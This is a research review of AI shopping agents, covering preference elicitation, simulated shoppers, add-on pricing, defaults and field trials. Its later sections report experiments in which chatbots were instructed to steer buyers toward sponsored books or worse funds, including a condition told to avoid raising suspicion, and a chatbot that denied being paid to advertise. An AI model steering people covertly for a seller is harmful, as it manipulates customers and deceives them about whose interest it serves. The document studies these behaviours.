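The researchers then tested five language models on simulated customers who form preferences in this way. Each model could talk with a customer for up to five turns before recommending five products, which were clothing, films or books. It succeeded if the customer picked the item that a real shopper had bought or rated highly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it received the customer's full preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to work them out in conversation. No model exceeded 56% in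 conversation for any type of product.

The models asked many questions (medians ranged from 6.5 to 9.5 per conversation) but did not explain technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and a fifth of its questions were requests to confirm what customers had already said clearly. When the researchers replaced the models' product descriptions with complete ones mid-conversation, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. An agent can therefore help a customer by describing a product better, without suggesting another.

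Newer models may do better, and the simulated customers were simpler than real ones, since they never changed or forgot a preference. But the study gives a reason to show a product that the customer won't buy. Seeing a wide boot and a narrow one may teach customers which width they need, a benefit the search model leaves out. An agent could use this reason to justify endless suggestions, so it should have a particular feature in mind that the next example would help the customer understand.

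### Keeping track of the answers

Models also have trouble deciding when to move from questions to a decision. *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general language models on whole shopping sessions with simulated customers and a catalogue of 3.28 million real products. Another model graded each session from 0 to 2 on several skills. The seven models averaged 1.37 for asking clarifying questions but only 0.59 for pacing the decision. GPT-5 had the highest pacing score, 0.94.

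On average, the simulated customers left without reaching a decision in 26% of sessions. In those sessions, the models' clarifying questions scored only slightly lower than in the others (1.25 compared with 1.43), but their scores for keeping track of the customer's needs were much lower (0.23 compared with 0.98). Clarifying questions waste the customer's time if the agent forgets the answers.

Yang and colleagues also built an agent with separate software that records the customer's needs and decides whether to ask, search, compare, recommend or confirm. It succeeded in 82% of sessions, compared with 71% for GPT-5, the best alternative.

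### Simulated shoppers who never get tired

Developers often test sales agents on simulated shoppers because real ones are slow and expensive to recruit. But a language model playing a shopper can read 20 product descriptions without effort, so it may not hesitate where a person would. In *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested existing simulated shoppers in situations that would overload a person to increasing degrees. When shopping for electronics, one of them, PersonaLens, bought something in 60% of sessions under low overload and 70% under severe overload.

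Li and colleagues added a step between finding a suitable product and agreeing to buy it. A language model rates how demanding the choice is, based on such things as the number of options and how hard they are to compare. The researchers combine these ratings into an overload effect, d, using results from Chernev and colleagues' analysis of choice overload. They start from a 50% chance of buying, in which case their formula simplifies to

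probability of buying = (1 − sin d)/2

The probability is 50% when d is 0 and falls to about 26% when d is 0.5. With this step, PersonaLens bought in 90% of sessions under low overload and 35% under severe overload, though each figure comes from only 40 sessions. The researchers built this drop into the formula, so it isn't new evidence that choice overload exists, but it does show how much a test can depend on the simulated shopper. In the search model, a shopper who never tires loses almost nothing by looking at another option, so a developer who relies on such shoppers may conclude that the agent should never stop offering options.

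*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated shoppers with real people. The researchers collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 people shopped for clothes with either a good agent or a deliberately unhelpful one. People were more frustrated and less satisfied with the unhelpful agent. All three types of simulated shopper differed noticeably from real people, but the two that drew on the real conversations reacted more realistically to the unhelpful agent than the one given only written instructions.

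### When a correctly ranked shortlist makes a customer worse off

A second suggestion can hurt a customer even if it takes no time to read, because the products people see together affect how they judge each one. Guo and colleagues recount that when the retailer Williams-Sonoma added a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of the existing model rose, although that model's price and quality hadn't changed.

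Guo and colleagues model a market with three products, A, B and C, in descending order of quality. Without AI, customers on a shopping platform compare only the two products it hosts, for instance A and C. With an AI assistant, each customer sees the two of the three that suit them best. The assistant has an exact measure of how much each customer is willing to pay for quality, and it ranks the products correctly. But when customers compare two products, they give less weight to price or quality, whichever differs by the smaller percentage between them.

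In an example with invented prices, three laptops are worth $1,000, $850 and $400 to a customer. Price differs more than quality in both comparisons, so the customer counts each dollar of quality as only 70 cents.

| Comparison | Laptop | Worth to the customer | Price | How good the deal seems | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | A | $1,000 | $600 | $100 | $400 |
| Without AI | C | $400 | $190 | $90 | $210 |
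| With the assistant | A | $1,000 | $590 | $110 | $410 |
| With the assistant | B | $850 | $480 | $115 | $370 |

Without AI, a customer buys option A and gains $400. With AI, the assistant ranks A first and A costs $10 less, but option B seems the better deal next to it, so the customer buys B and gains only $370. In the model, some customers can end up worse off in this way even while customers as a group benefit from lower prices and a wider choice.

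Guo and colleagues also consider an agent that picks one product and asks the customer only to approve it. If prices stay fixed, this agent avoids the problem because it weighs price and quality correctly. But sellers can respond by raising prices, since customers no longer undervalue the better product. In some cases, customers as a group end up worse off than they would be without AI.

The shortlist harms the customer even though the assistant knows their preferences perfectly and isn't trying to mislead them. A store's agent knows much less and may have a reason to favour B. If it is confident that A suits the customer best, it could recommend A alone and offer to show alternatives. If it also shows B, it can explain what the customer would give up to save $110.

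## When do upsells, add-ons and preselected choices serve the buyer?

Unlike another laptop on the list, an add-on doesn't compete with the laptops already there, because the customer can buy it along with one of them. Its value depends on what the customer is already buying, and the store often knows more about that than the customer does.

### What a good offer does

Someone who buys a laptop to use with an old monitor may need a $15 adapter and not find out until the laptop arrives. An agent that mentions the adapter saves them a second order and a few days' wait. An upsell can help too. If the customer says they also edit video and the $780 laptop would handle it poorly, the agent should tell them. The $1,050 model is then a good offer if the better performance is worth at least the extra $270 to them.

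Insurance can be worth buying even though customers on average get back less than they pay, because it covers losses they could not bear. For example, car dealers often sell guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance with a car. If a thief steals a car worth £12,000 while its owner still owes £15,000 on it, ordinary motor insurance pays £12,000 and GAP insurance can pay the other £3,000. An owner without savings might sensibly buy that cover, and might never have heard of it if the dealer hadn't mentioned it.

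### Why sellers keep the price of extras out of sight

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) explains why a store may be able to charge too much for extras without a rival advertising honest prices and taking its customers.

Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide. Guests don't think about extras when they book, but each ends up spending $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which for simplicity cost the hotel nothing. Competition then pushes the advertised room price down to $80. A rival could charge $100, include the extras and warn guests about the first hotel's prices, but this wouldn't win them over. A guest who heeds the warning can book the $80 room and avoid the extras, for instance by taking taxis instead of renting a car that needs parking. If this causes $10 worth of inconvenience, the guest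 is still $10 better off than at the rival. Gabaix and Laibson call the rival's problem the "curse of debiasing".

Their full model has two kinds of customer. Aware customers expect any hidden price to be high and can avoid the extras at a cost of e in effort. Unaware customers compare only the price of the main product, and later buy the extras at any price up to a maximum, p̄. A hotel that charges p̄ for extras sells them only to unaware guests. If these are a share α of all guests, it earns αp̄ per guest. A hotel that charges e sells extras to everyone and earns e per guest. Hiding a high price therefore pays when

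α > e/p̄

With the numbers above, the threshold is $10/$20, or half of all guests. The table shows what happens under perfect competition, when hotels only cover their costs.

| Share of guests who are unaware | Room price | Price of extras | Total for an unaware guest | Total for an aware guest, including effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $90 | $10, advertised | $100 | $100 |
| 60% | $88 | $20, hidden | $108 | $98 |
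| 100% | $80 | $20, hidden | $100 | – |

When 60% of guests are unaware, they subsidise the others. The hotels make no extra profit, because competition makes them pass the income from extras back to guests as cheaper rooms. A shopper's own AI agent that always checked the price of extras would make its user an aware customer. But if such agents reduced the unaware share from 60% to 55%, the room would cost $89 and the remaining unaware guests would pay $109 in total. Those guests would benefit only once the share fell below half and hotels stopped hiding the price.

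Gabaix and Laibson cite printers as a real case. Ink cartridges cost about ten times as much as the printer over its life, and only 3% of owners in one survey said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer. The store in the laptop example has similar pricing, earning 4% on the laptop and 60% on the protection plan. Its agent could easily tell customers what the plan is worth, but the store has little reason to instruct it to.

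### Insurance at the point of sale

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, studied five kinds of insurance that firms sell both separately and as an add-on to another purchase. Its report, *General insurance add-ons* (2014), found that 58% of people who bought insurance as an add-on hadn't considered any other policy, compared with 22% of those who bought it separately. Three or four months later, 69% of add-on buyers couldn't say roughly what they had paid, and 19% didn't know they had the insurance.

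The two groups of buyers may have differed in other ways, so the FCA also ran an experiment. About 1,500 people did simplified online shopping tasks, such as buying a laptop with optional insurance. When they saw the insurance price alongside the laptop's from the start, 17% bought the first insurance offer they saw. When they saw it only after choosing the laptop, 65% of those who bought insurance took the first offer without looking at any other. According to an FCA summary (2014), people paid an average of £72 for insurance when they bought it separately, £89 when they saw both prices at the start and £102 when they saw the insurance price late.

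Showing the price late also made people less sensitive to bad value. When a policy cost more than 4.5 times its expected payout, people accepted 23% of offers if the price came late, but only 5% if they saw it from the start.

Real policies were often poor value too. Insurers paid out only 10% of what add-on buyers spent on GAP insurance, and less than 9% for personal accident cover. The FCA estimated that people overpaid for the five kinds of add-on by £108 million to £200 million a year. It accepted that buyers might get some of this money back through cheaper cars or holidays, as in Gabaix and Laibson's model, but thought it highly unlikely that they got it all back.

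The FCA was much less worried about travel insurance, which people buy often and understand fairly well. Only 13% of add-on buyers had not thought about it before that day, compared with 59% for GAP insurance. It is probably less risky for an agent to suggest a familiar product than one the customer has never had to price.

In the survey, 92% of buyers said they had felt no pressure, and 86% said they would buy the insurance again. Yet add-on buyers could not correctly answer 54% of simple questions about what their policy covered, and people who had bought separately did almost as badly (52%). A deployer that judges its agent's add-on sales by customer satisfaction could easily miss a similar lack of understanding.

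### A two-day pause

From September 2015, the FCA required car dealers to give customers written information about guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance, including the fact that they could buy it elsewhere. Dealers also had to wait two clear days before completing the insurance sale, although customers could choose to complete it the day after the dealer introduced the insurance. *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention* (Brauner, Charles and colleagues, 2018) compared the results with the FCA's expectations.

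| | What the FCA expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on sales | Up to 32.5% lower | 16% to 23% lower |
| Share of GAP policies sold separately | Up to 40% | 8%, up from 6% |
| Add-on prices | Up to 17% lower | 2% to 3% lower |

Brauner and colleagues measure the changes in add-on sales and prices against their estimate of what would have happened without the rules. More than twice as many customers shopped around, but few switched to a separate policy, and some decided they didn't want GAP insurance at all. Brauner and colleagues conclude that when the seller introduces customers to a product, weakening the seller's advantage mostly reduces sales and sends few customers to competitors. They put the benefit to consumers at £26 million to £28 million a year, well above what the rules cost firms.

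The pause helped people avoid a purchase they didn't want, but it did not make the insurance good value. According to the FCA, insurers paid out only 6% of GAP premiums in claims in 2022, and some paid up to 70% in commission to the firms involved in selling it. Motor Finance Online, also citing the FCA, reports that 0.34% of people who bought GAP insurance as an add-on made a claim, compared with 1.8% of those who bought it separately. In 2024, insurers suspended sales at the FCA's request, and the first to restart did so with much lower commission.

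### A fee at the end of a ticket purchase

The ticket resale site StubHub tested the effect of showing fees late in an experiment with several million visitors. Until August 2015, every price it showed included its fees of about 15%. Then, for about ten days, half of its American visitors didn't see the fees until checkout. *Price Salience and Product Choice* (Blake, Moshary and colleagues, 2020) reports that these visitors were 14% more likely to buy a ticket and spent about 21% more overall. Buyers couldn't decline StubHub's fee, so the experiment is evidence about showing charges late in general, not about optional extras.

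The hidden fee also worked as an upsell. Buyers who saw it late chose tickets that were about 5% more expensive and more often in the front rows. A buyer comparing a $100 seat with a $200 seat thinks the better one costs $100 more, but the fee makes the real difference $115. An agent that leaves fees out of its first recommendation could also lead customers to a more expensive product, without suggesting an upgrade.

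Many customers turned back when they saw the full price. At the last step, those who had just learned of the fee were 45% less likely to complete the purchase than those who had known all along. But the lower initial prices had drawn so many more people towards the checkout that sales still rose. Experience helped only a little, as the late fee still raised spending by 15% among people who had visited the site at least ten times before.

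Revealing fees late in a purchase doesn't always increase sales. Blake and colleagues cite a study of more than 34,000 customers at a German cinema, which showed its surcharge for 3D films only at the checkout. More people started to buy, but more also dropped out, and the two effects cancelled out. StubHub, however, began showing fees late across its whole site after its experiment. In August 2024, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued the company over hidden fees and other tactics, according to Deceptive Design, a website that campaigns against manipulative design.

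### The laptop's protection plan

In the invented laptop example, the store charges $149 for its protection plan. Suppose 6% of these laptops need a covered repair, and each repair costs $300. The plan then saves the average customer 0.06 × $300 = $18 in repair costs, but its price is more than eight times that.

The plan may also give customers peace of mind. Economists can estimate what that is worth by assuming that a dollar matters more to people who have fewer of them. In one common version, losing a given percentage of one's money hurts equally, however much one has. A customer with $5,000 would then pay up to about $18.50 for the plan. A customer with $310, who would have $10 left after a repair, would pay up to about $58, so even this customer should refuse the plan at $149.

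Other facts could change the answer, as these invented cases show.

| What is different | Average benefit | Worth the price? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% × $300 = $18 | No |
| The plan also covers drops and spills, so the chance of a claim is 25% | 25% × $300 = $75 | No |
| The chance is 25%, and each claim saves the customer from buying a new $780 laptop | 25% × $780 = $195 | Yes |
| The customer couldn't pay for a repair and would also lose $3,000 of work | 6% × $3,300 = $198 | Yes, if the plan provides a replacement immediately |
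| The plan costs $15 | 6% × $300 = $18 | Yes |

The plan is worth less if the manufacturer's warranty or the customer's home insurance already pays for some of the same repairs. In the FCA's survey, 64% of add-on buyers had not considered whether they were already covered.

The store's 60% share also limits what the plan can pay out. It leaves $59.60 of the $149 for claims and the provider's other costs, so the provider loses money if claims exceed 40% of the price. FCA figures for 2025 show that British insurers paid out 36% of premiums for gadget insurance, down from 42% the year before. At 36%, a $149 plan would return about $54. According to the FCA's 2014 study, the Office of Fair Trading, then Britain's consumer regulator, found problems with extended warranties similar to those with other add-ons.

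A store that sells thousands of laptops can estimate how often they break and what repairs cost. If its agent told customers that 6 in 100 buyers need a $300 repair, most could judge a protection plan for themselves instead of having to guess its value from a promise of peace of mind.

### Why people keep what someone else selected

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) discusses three reasons people keep a default. Changing it takes effort. People may also read it as advice from whoever set it, or feel that they already own the option, so removing it seems like a loss. An agent that says "I've added the protection plan for you" could involve all three. The implied advice may be especially persuasive if the agent has just spent ten minutes helping the customer choose a laptop.

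Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in versions of the same choice, covering 73,675 people. Preselecting an option raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In studies of yes-or-no choices, this meant a difference of about 27 percentage points. Results varied widely, with 46 comparisons showing a clear increase, ten showing no clear effect and two showing a decrease.

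Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other decisions. They also worked better when independent raters thought the design implied advice or created a sense of ownership. The raters' scores for the effort of opting out made no difference to how well defaults worked, but few of the studies made opting out difficult, so this is weak evidence that effort doesn't matter.

The FCA found that one insurer sold legal costs cover, a common add-on to motor insurance, to 80% of customers at a brand that preselected it and about 40% at a brand that did not. The insurer had not assigned customers to brands at random, so the default may not explain the whole difference. Another large insurer said that customers claimed least often on policies they had to opt out of. We would expect this if some of them didn't need the cover or didn't know they had it.

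White and colleagues (2021) report in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and little or none when they had longer. A customer rushing through checkout may therefore be more likely to keep a preselected extra they would otherwise have removed.

### The dispute over nudges

Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is set up, meant to influence people while leaving them free to choose. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measured effects of nudges and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. But researchers may leave disappointing results unpublished, which makes the published average too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) corrected for this in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and estimated an average of 0.04. Another team's correction gave −0.01.

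Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) questions these corrections. About 91% of the published effects are positive. The corrections rely on models in which the true effects follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, it must contain about as many negative effects as positive ones, so under these models many negative results must have gone unpublished. But most nudges may do very little, while a few do a lot and hardly any backfire. The published results look much the same in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

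Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects alone average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. This is weaker evidence for nudges than it may seem, because the positive effects would average above zero even if all the effects were spread evenly around zero. Nobody designing a nudge knows in advance whether its effect will be positive.

Both sides accept that nudges vary greatly in how well they work. PsyPost (2022) quotes Maier and colleagues as writing that "some nudges might be effective" even where the average effect is close to zero. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated the average effect in their studies of defaults, although they warn that tests for such bias are less reliable when results vary so much.

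An average effect near zero would do little to protect customers, because a store can test many designs and keep the ones that increase sales. StubHub did this with fees shown late in checkout. Customers then see a design that has already worked on people like them, so the average across all the designs researchers have tried is a poor guide to its effect.

### When the agent fills the cart

An agent can't fill a cart without setting some defaults. A customer who asks for "coffee, pasta and something for the cat" leaves the agent to choose the brands, pack sizes and delivery speed. The agent can base these choices on what the customer has said or bought before, or on what earns the store most. Picking a 24-pack of cat food because the customer usually buys that size saves them work. If the agent picks it for its higher margin instead, the customer sees the same item and may assume the agent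 chose it to suit them.

An item can be profitable for the store and still right for the customer. The monitor adapter belongs in the cart if the customer asked for everything they need to connect their old monitor, even if the store earns 70% on it. The test is whether the agent would have added the item if the store earned nothing from it. The protection plan in the laptop example fails this test because the customer asked for a laptop under $900 and never mentioned insurance. The agent has to pick a delivery speed, but it can leave the plan out.

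Defaults based on a customer's wishes can also be wrong. A customer who bought cat food last month may have bought it for a neighbour's cat. The agent can make such mistakes easy to correct by listing what it chose for the customer and why, for example "the same size as last time".

### Paid extras and consent

European Union law restricts preselected extras. Under Article 22 of the Consumer Rights Directive (2011), a trader must get the customer's express consent to any payment beyond the price of the main purchase. If the trader relies on a default that the customer has to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, the customer can claim the extra payment back. The wording covers "default options", so it probably applies to an agent that puts a protection plan in the cart without asking, though it doesn't stop the agent from offering the plan.

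A separate EU rule for air travel requires sellers to state the price of optional extras at the start of the booking and add them only if the customer opts in. In 2012, the EU's Court of Justice applied it to ebookers.com, a travel site that automatically added cancellation insurance to flight bookings. The court held that the rule covered the insurance even though another company provided it. In Britain, the FCA's 2014 study proposed banning pre-ticked boxes for add-ons, and the ban took effect in 2016.

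An agent can instead ask for an active choice, where the customer has to say yes or no and neither answer is preselected. Both answers then take about the same effort, and the customer doesn't start out feeling they own the plan. The wording can still imply advice. "Would you like to protect your new laptop?" makes refusal sound careless. "The plan costs $149, and about 6 in 100 buyers need a $300 repair. Do you want it?" gives the customer a reason to answer either way.

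Each question also takes some of the customer's time. Someone buying motor insurance could face up to seven add-ons at once, according to the FCA's study, and an agent that asked for an active choice on each would be tiresome even if it worded every question fairly. The agent could instead ask about an extra when something the customer has said suggests they may need it, and leave the others on the product page.

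## How far can a conversational agent steer shoppers, and do they notice?

Customers may buy an extra simply because it is selected by default. An agent can also persuade them to choose a product by praising it, finding reasons it suits them or pointing out faults in the alternatives. Several research teams have measured how well this persuasion works by telling a language model which product to promote and recording what people chose.

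### An online bookshop with random sponsors

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments from January and February 2026. The researchers preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read eBooks. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it free after the study.

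The researchers' software randomly marked one in five of the books it showed as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Each participant shopped in one of five ways. Some used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top without saying so. Others used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, sponsored one first, with the catalogue's descriptions. In the other three versions, the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and was instructed to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. One version did only this, another also warned participants that it would promote some books and labelled them "Sponsored", and the last was also told to avoid raising suspicion.

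After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Salvi and colleagues scored each participant by the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and gave a zero to anyone who said they had noticed no bias.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
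| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Moving shoppers from a search page to a chatbot did not by itself significantly change the share who chose a sponsored book. Telling the chatbot to persuade raised that share by 34 percentage points. The researchers found no significant differences between the five models they used (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b).

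The warning and label lowered the share of people who chose a book the chatbot was promoting by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise, so labels may do some good. But more than half of the warned people still chose one of the promoted books.

### How the chatbots argued

Salvi and colleagues also classified what the chatbots wrote about each book. The chatbots used superlatives or emotional language for almost every sponsored book, and often tied the book to something the reader had said they liked. In the version with open persuasion, descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average.

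How the chatbots treated the other books seems to have mattered more. They far more often added caveats or warnings to them (a difference of 55 points) or described them so flatly that readers would have little reason to pick them (42 points). Of all the techniques, these two had the strongest statistical link with choosing the sponsored book. The link may not be causal, because the chatbots decided when to use each technique, and a hesitant reader may have prompted more caveats. Praise was so common that the researchers could hardly compare conversations with and without it.

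Outright false claims were rare, and only about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others. Banning the agent from lying could therefore leave most of this persuasion in place. Every sentence in a lukewarm description may be true, and the customer can't see that the agent would have written a more enthusiastic one if the store earned more from that book.

This makes it harder to write a stopping rule. A rule that only counted offers would treat all four chatbots alike, because each showed five books at a time. In the laptop example, an agent that included the $1,050 model in its first list could steer the customer without making an extra offer. It could say that the $780 laptop "does the job, though some writers find the keyboard shallow" and give the $1,050 one a warm paragraph about long days of work. A stopping rule therefore needs a second rule requiring the agent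 to describe products in the same way, regardless of how much the seller earns from them.

### Why noticing is rare, and not much protection

The detection scores are low mainly because few people noticed any bias. In the version with open persuasion, 78% of participants noticed nothing, but 80% of the books named by those who did notice bias were sponsored.

Some people will report bias regardless of what the system does. When it only changed the order of the books, about 11% reported bias, and on the search page they named sponsored books at close to the rate expected from guessing. With the concealed version, 14.6% reported bias, which is not a statistically significant increase, but the share of sponsored choices was 14 percentage points higher than with placement alone. A store that monitored only complaints about bias would be unlikely to discover such an agent.

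More people noticed the steering in a simpler experiment. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed just two products with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, then made a hypothetical purchase. The assistant asked what they wanted and subtly promoted one product, without lying. About 61% realised it was trying to influence them, perhaps because one-sided advice is easier to spot when there are only two products. Even so, about 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product, and the effect remained significant among those who had noticed.

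A customer who spots a sales pitch still has to work out what an unbiased adviser would have told them. For example, they may realise that the agent is promoting one laptop but not know whether the other really has a shallow keyboard, as the agent claims. We therefore can't count on customers to stop a persuasive agent themselves, even if they recognise what it is doing.

### Did the persuaded readers lose anything?

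Salvi and colleagues tried to measure whether persuasion left people with books they valued less. After the shopping task, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. The researchers then told them about the sponsorship and which books it covered, and let them choose again.

| Version | Kept the book at first | Kept it after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 33.1% | 31.8% |
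| Chat, sponsored book first | 30.3% | 27.0% |
| Chat with persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 38.8% | 33.8% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% |

At first, people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books at least as often as the others, with no significant differences. They were also about as confident that the book suited them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had really convinced people, since those who had only given in to pressure would readily have taken the dollar.

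There is a good case that the persuasion did little harm. The software picked sponsored books at random from those that matched the reader's request, so on average they were as good and as cheap as the rest. A keen reader of thrillers may be equally happy with any of five well-reviewed ones. A large loss is also unlikely, since the results are compatible with a change in the share of readers who kept their book ranging from a drop of about 5 percentage points to a rise of 14, compared with the search page.

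Alternatively, the test may have been too coarse to find the harm. It registers a loss only if the value someone puts on their book falls from above $1 to below it. For example, someone who would have valued their own choice at $1.80 but values the sponsored book at $1.20 keeps the book either way, so the test misses a loss of a third. About two-thirds of participants took the dollar whichever version they used, so for most people the test could not show a further fall. In a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the money, which suggests that few people valued their book at more than that.

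The timing is also a problem, because participants decided a few minutes after a chatbot had told them how much they would love the book and before they had read any of it. If the chatbot exaggerated, that still affected how much the book seemed to be worth. A better test would ask them again after they had read the book.

After learning about the sponsorship, 26 of the roughly 150 people who had kept their book in the version with open persuasion took the dollar instead, and 5 people switched the other way. Those who took the dollar may have been annoyed at being manipulated rather than judging the book differently. The share keeping their book also fell by 3 points among people whose chatbot had only put sponsored books first. It fell just as much in the labelled version as in the unlabelled ones, although its participants had known about the promotion from the start. Salvi and colleagues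 suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it to what the chatbot told them.

The experiment tells us less about expensive upsells. Nobody paid for their book, and the sponsored books cost no more than the others. The customer in the laptop example would have to spend another $270 and exceed their own limit, which gives them a much stronger reason to resist. But a real store can choose which customers to approach and what to offer them, whereas these chatbots had to promote whatever book the software picked.

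### When the promoted product is worse or dearer

In another experiment, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Which fund was better didn't depend on taste, so the people the chatbot misled did lose something. Human advisers with a financial incentive also moved choices towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot.

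Greubel and colleagues also presented the chatbot as belonging to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest in the choice, but this did not reduce the chatbot's influence. The result resembles the one with labelled books, but the stakes are clearer because customers who discounted the bank's advice could have chosen a better fund. Customers also gain from honest advice, so a rule that stopped an agent from recommending anything would deprive them of that gain while protecting them from bad advice.

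There seems to be no direct evidence on how much less people will pay for advice, or for a product, once they can see that the adviser profits. The closest study is about the quality of advice. *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026) found that people would pay for a better recommendation algorithm but underestimated how much they could gain from one. If customers undervalue good advice in general, a store with an honest agent may find it hard to win them from a store with a pushy one.

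Chatbots may also lead people to more expensive products even when no seller has instructed them to. In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal ran a laboratory experiment with real purchases. According to ProMarket, people who shopped with AI chatbots ended up with established brands at higher prices, without a clear improvement in quality. Removing the commission from an agent's instructions may therefore not be enough to make its suggestions good value.

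### Advertisements inside an answer

Customers who have asked for something else may not look for a sales pitch. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers to everyday requests, such as meal plans and cover letters. They gave each of 179 people either this chatbot, the same one with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of each reply containing an advertisement, or one without advertisements.

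About half of the people with the link didn't notice it, and very few clicked it. People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies with none, at least when the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested. When the advertisements were labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. Each combination of model and version had only about 30 people, so the exact differences are uncertain. But a company that judged its chatbot by user ratings could easily conclude that it should include advertisements and leave them unlabelled.

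In the study *Ads That Talk Back*, many participants who wanted fewer advertisements asked the chatbot directly. One wrote "Remove the portion about Nike, please", according to a presentation of the study. Another complained that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. People expect to be able to ask an agent why it recommends something and to tell it to stop, so a settings page behind a small link is a poor substitute.

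Readers also care where an advertisement appears. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, collected 18,576 human judgements on pairs of replies that differed only in where the advertisement appeared. People tended to like positions less when they made the advertisement easier to see. When the advertisement was labelled, their preferred position moved towards the end of the reply, after the answer. A store's agent could likewise answer the customer's question first and mention a paid offer afterwards. However, people's dislike of visible advertisements is a reason not to let popularity alone decide how visible they are.

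### Chatbots in real shops

Field experiments with chatbots, like the one at Alibaba, are better evidence about sales than about whether customers were better off. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with seven uses of AI on a large international retail platform in 2023 and 2024. The effects on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3% increase. The largest came from adding a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, where there had been no such service, and returns and ratings did not get worse. These customers may mostly have needed answers, which is a better reason to buy than pressure.

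The largest such trial from 2026 comes from a company that sells Javo, the agent being tested. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a model trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations, on 100 websites between May and September. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to an agent running on GPT-5.2, to no agent, or, on some sites, to human staff. The AI agents identified themselves as AI, could greet a visitor unprompted only once per session, and had instructions not to use tactics such as false urgency.

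Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Customers didn't seem to regret their purchases, since they returned 4.0% of orders, compared with 4.1% without an agent, and complained slightly less often. If these results hold up, an agent can sell more without obvious pressure, even if it can greet shoppers uninvited only once.

These results warrant caution. Tannenbaum runs the company behind Javo and says the study had no registration or independent statistical review. Javo also earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent but only 10.0% more than no agent, which implies that the GPT-5.2 agent earned roughly 6% less per visitor than no agent. That is possible, but surprising because an earlier chatbot raised sales.

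Returns also miss some kinds of harm. A customer can send back a laptop that is too heavy, but won't cancel a protection plan they don't know they have, and some add-on buyers in the FCA's survey didn't know they had the product. Comparisons between customers who use an agent and those who don't, such as Walmart's figure for Sparky, are also unreliable, because the two groups may already differ. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that the people who took up an assistant on Ctrip, a Chinese travel site, were disproportionately those with an established relationship with the platform.

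Disclosing that the seller is a machine is different from disclosing who pays it. Tannenbaum recounts a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient staff, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the company told customers at the start that they were talking to a bot. In the 2026 trial, 11.26% of the visitors who talked to Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who talked to human staff, although Javo had said it was an AI. Customers may have become used to chatbots since the earlier experiment. The law often requires companies to disclose that the seller is a machine, but customers can't learn from that which laptop earns the store more.

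*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes a field experiment that would come closer to measuring the downsides of persuasion. The experiment would randomly assign real visitors to an agent that puts the buyer first, the same agent with sales instructions, or a specialist sales model, all with the same tools. Besides revenue, the researchers would track returns, complaints, whether the agent disclosed the total cost, and how often it missed a product that suited the customer.

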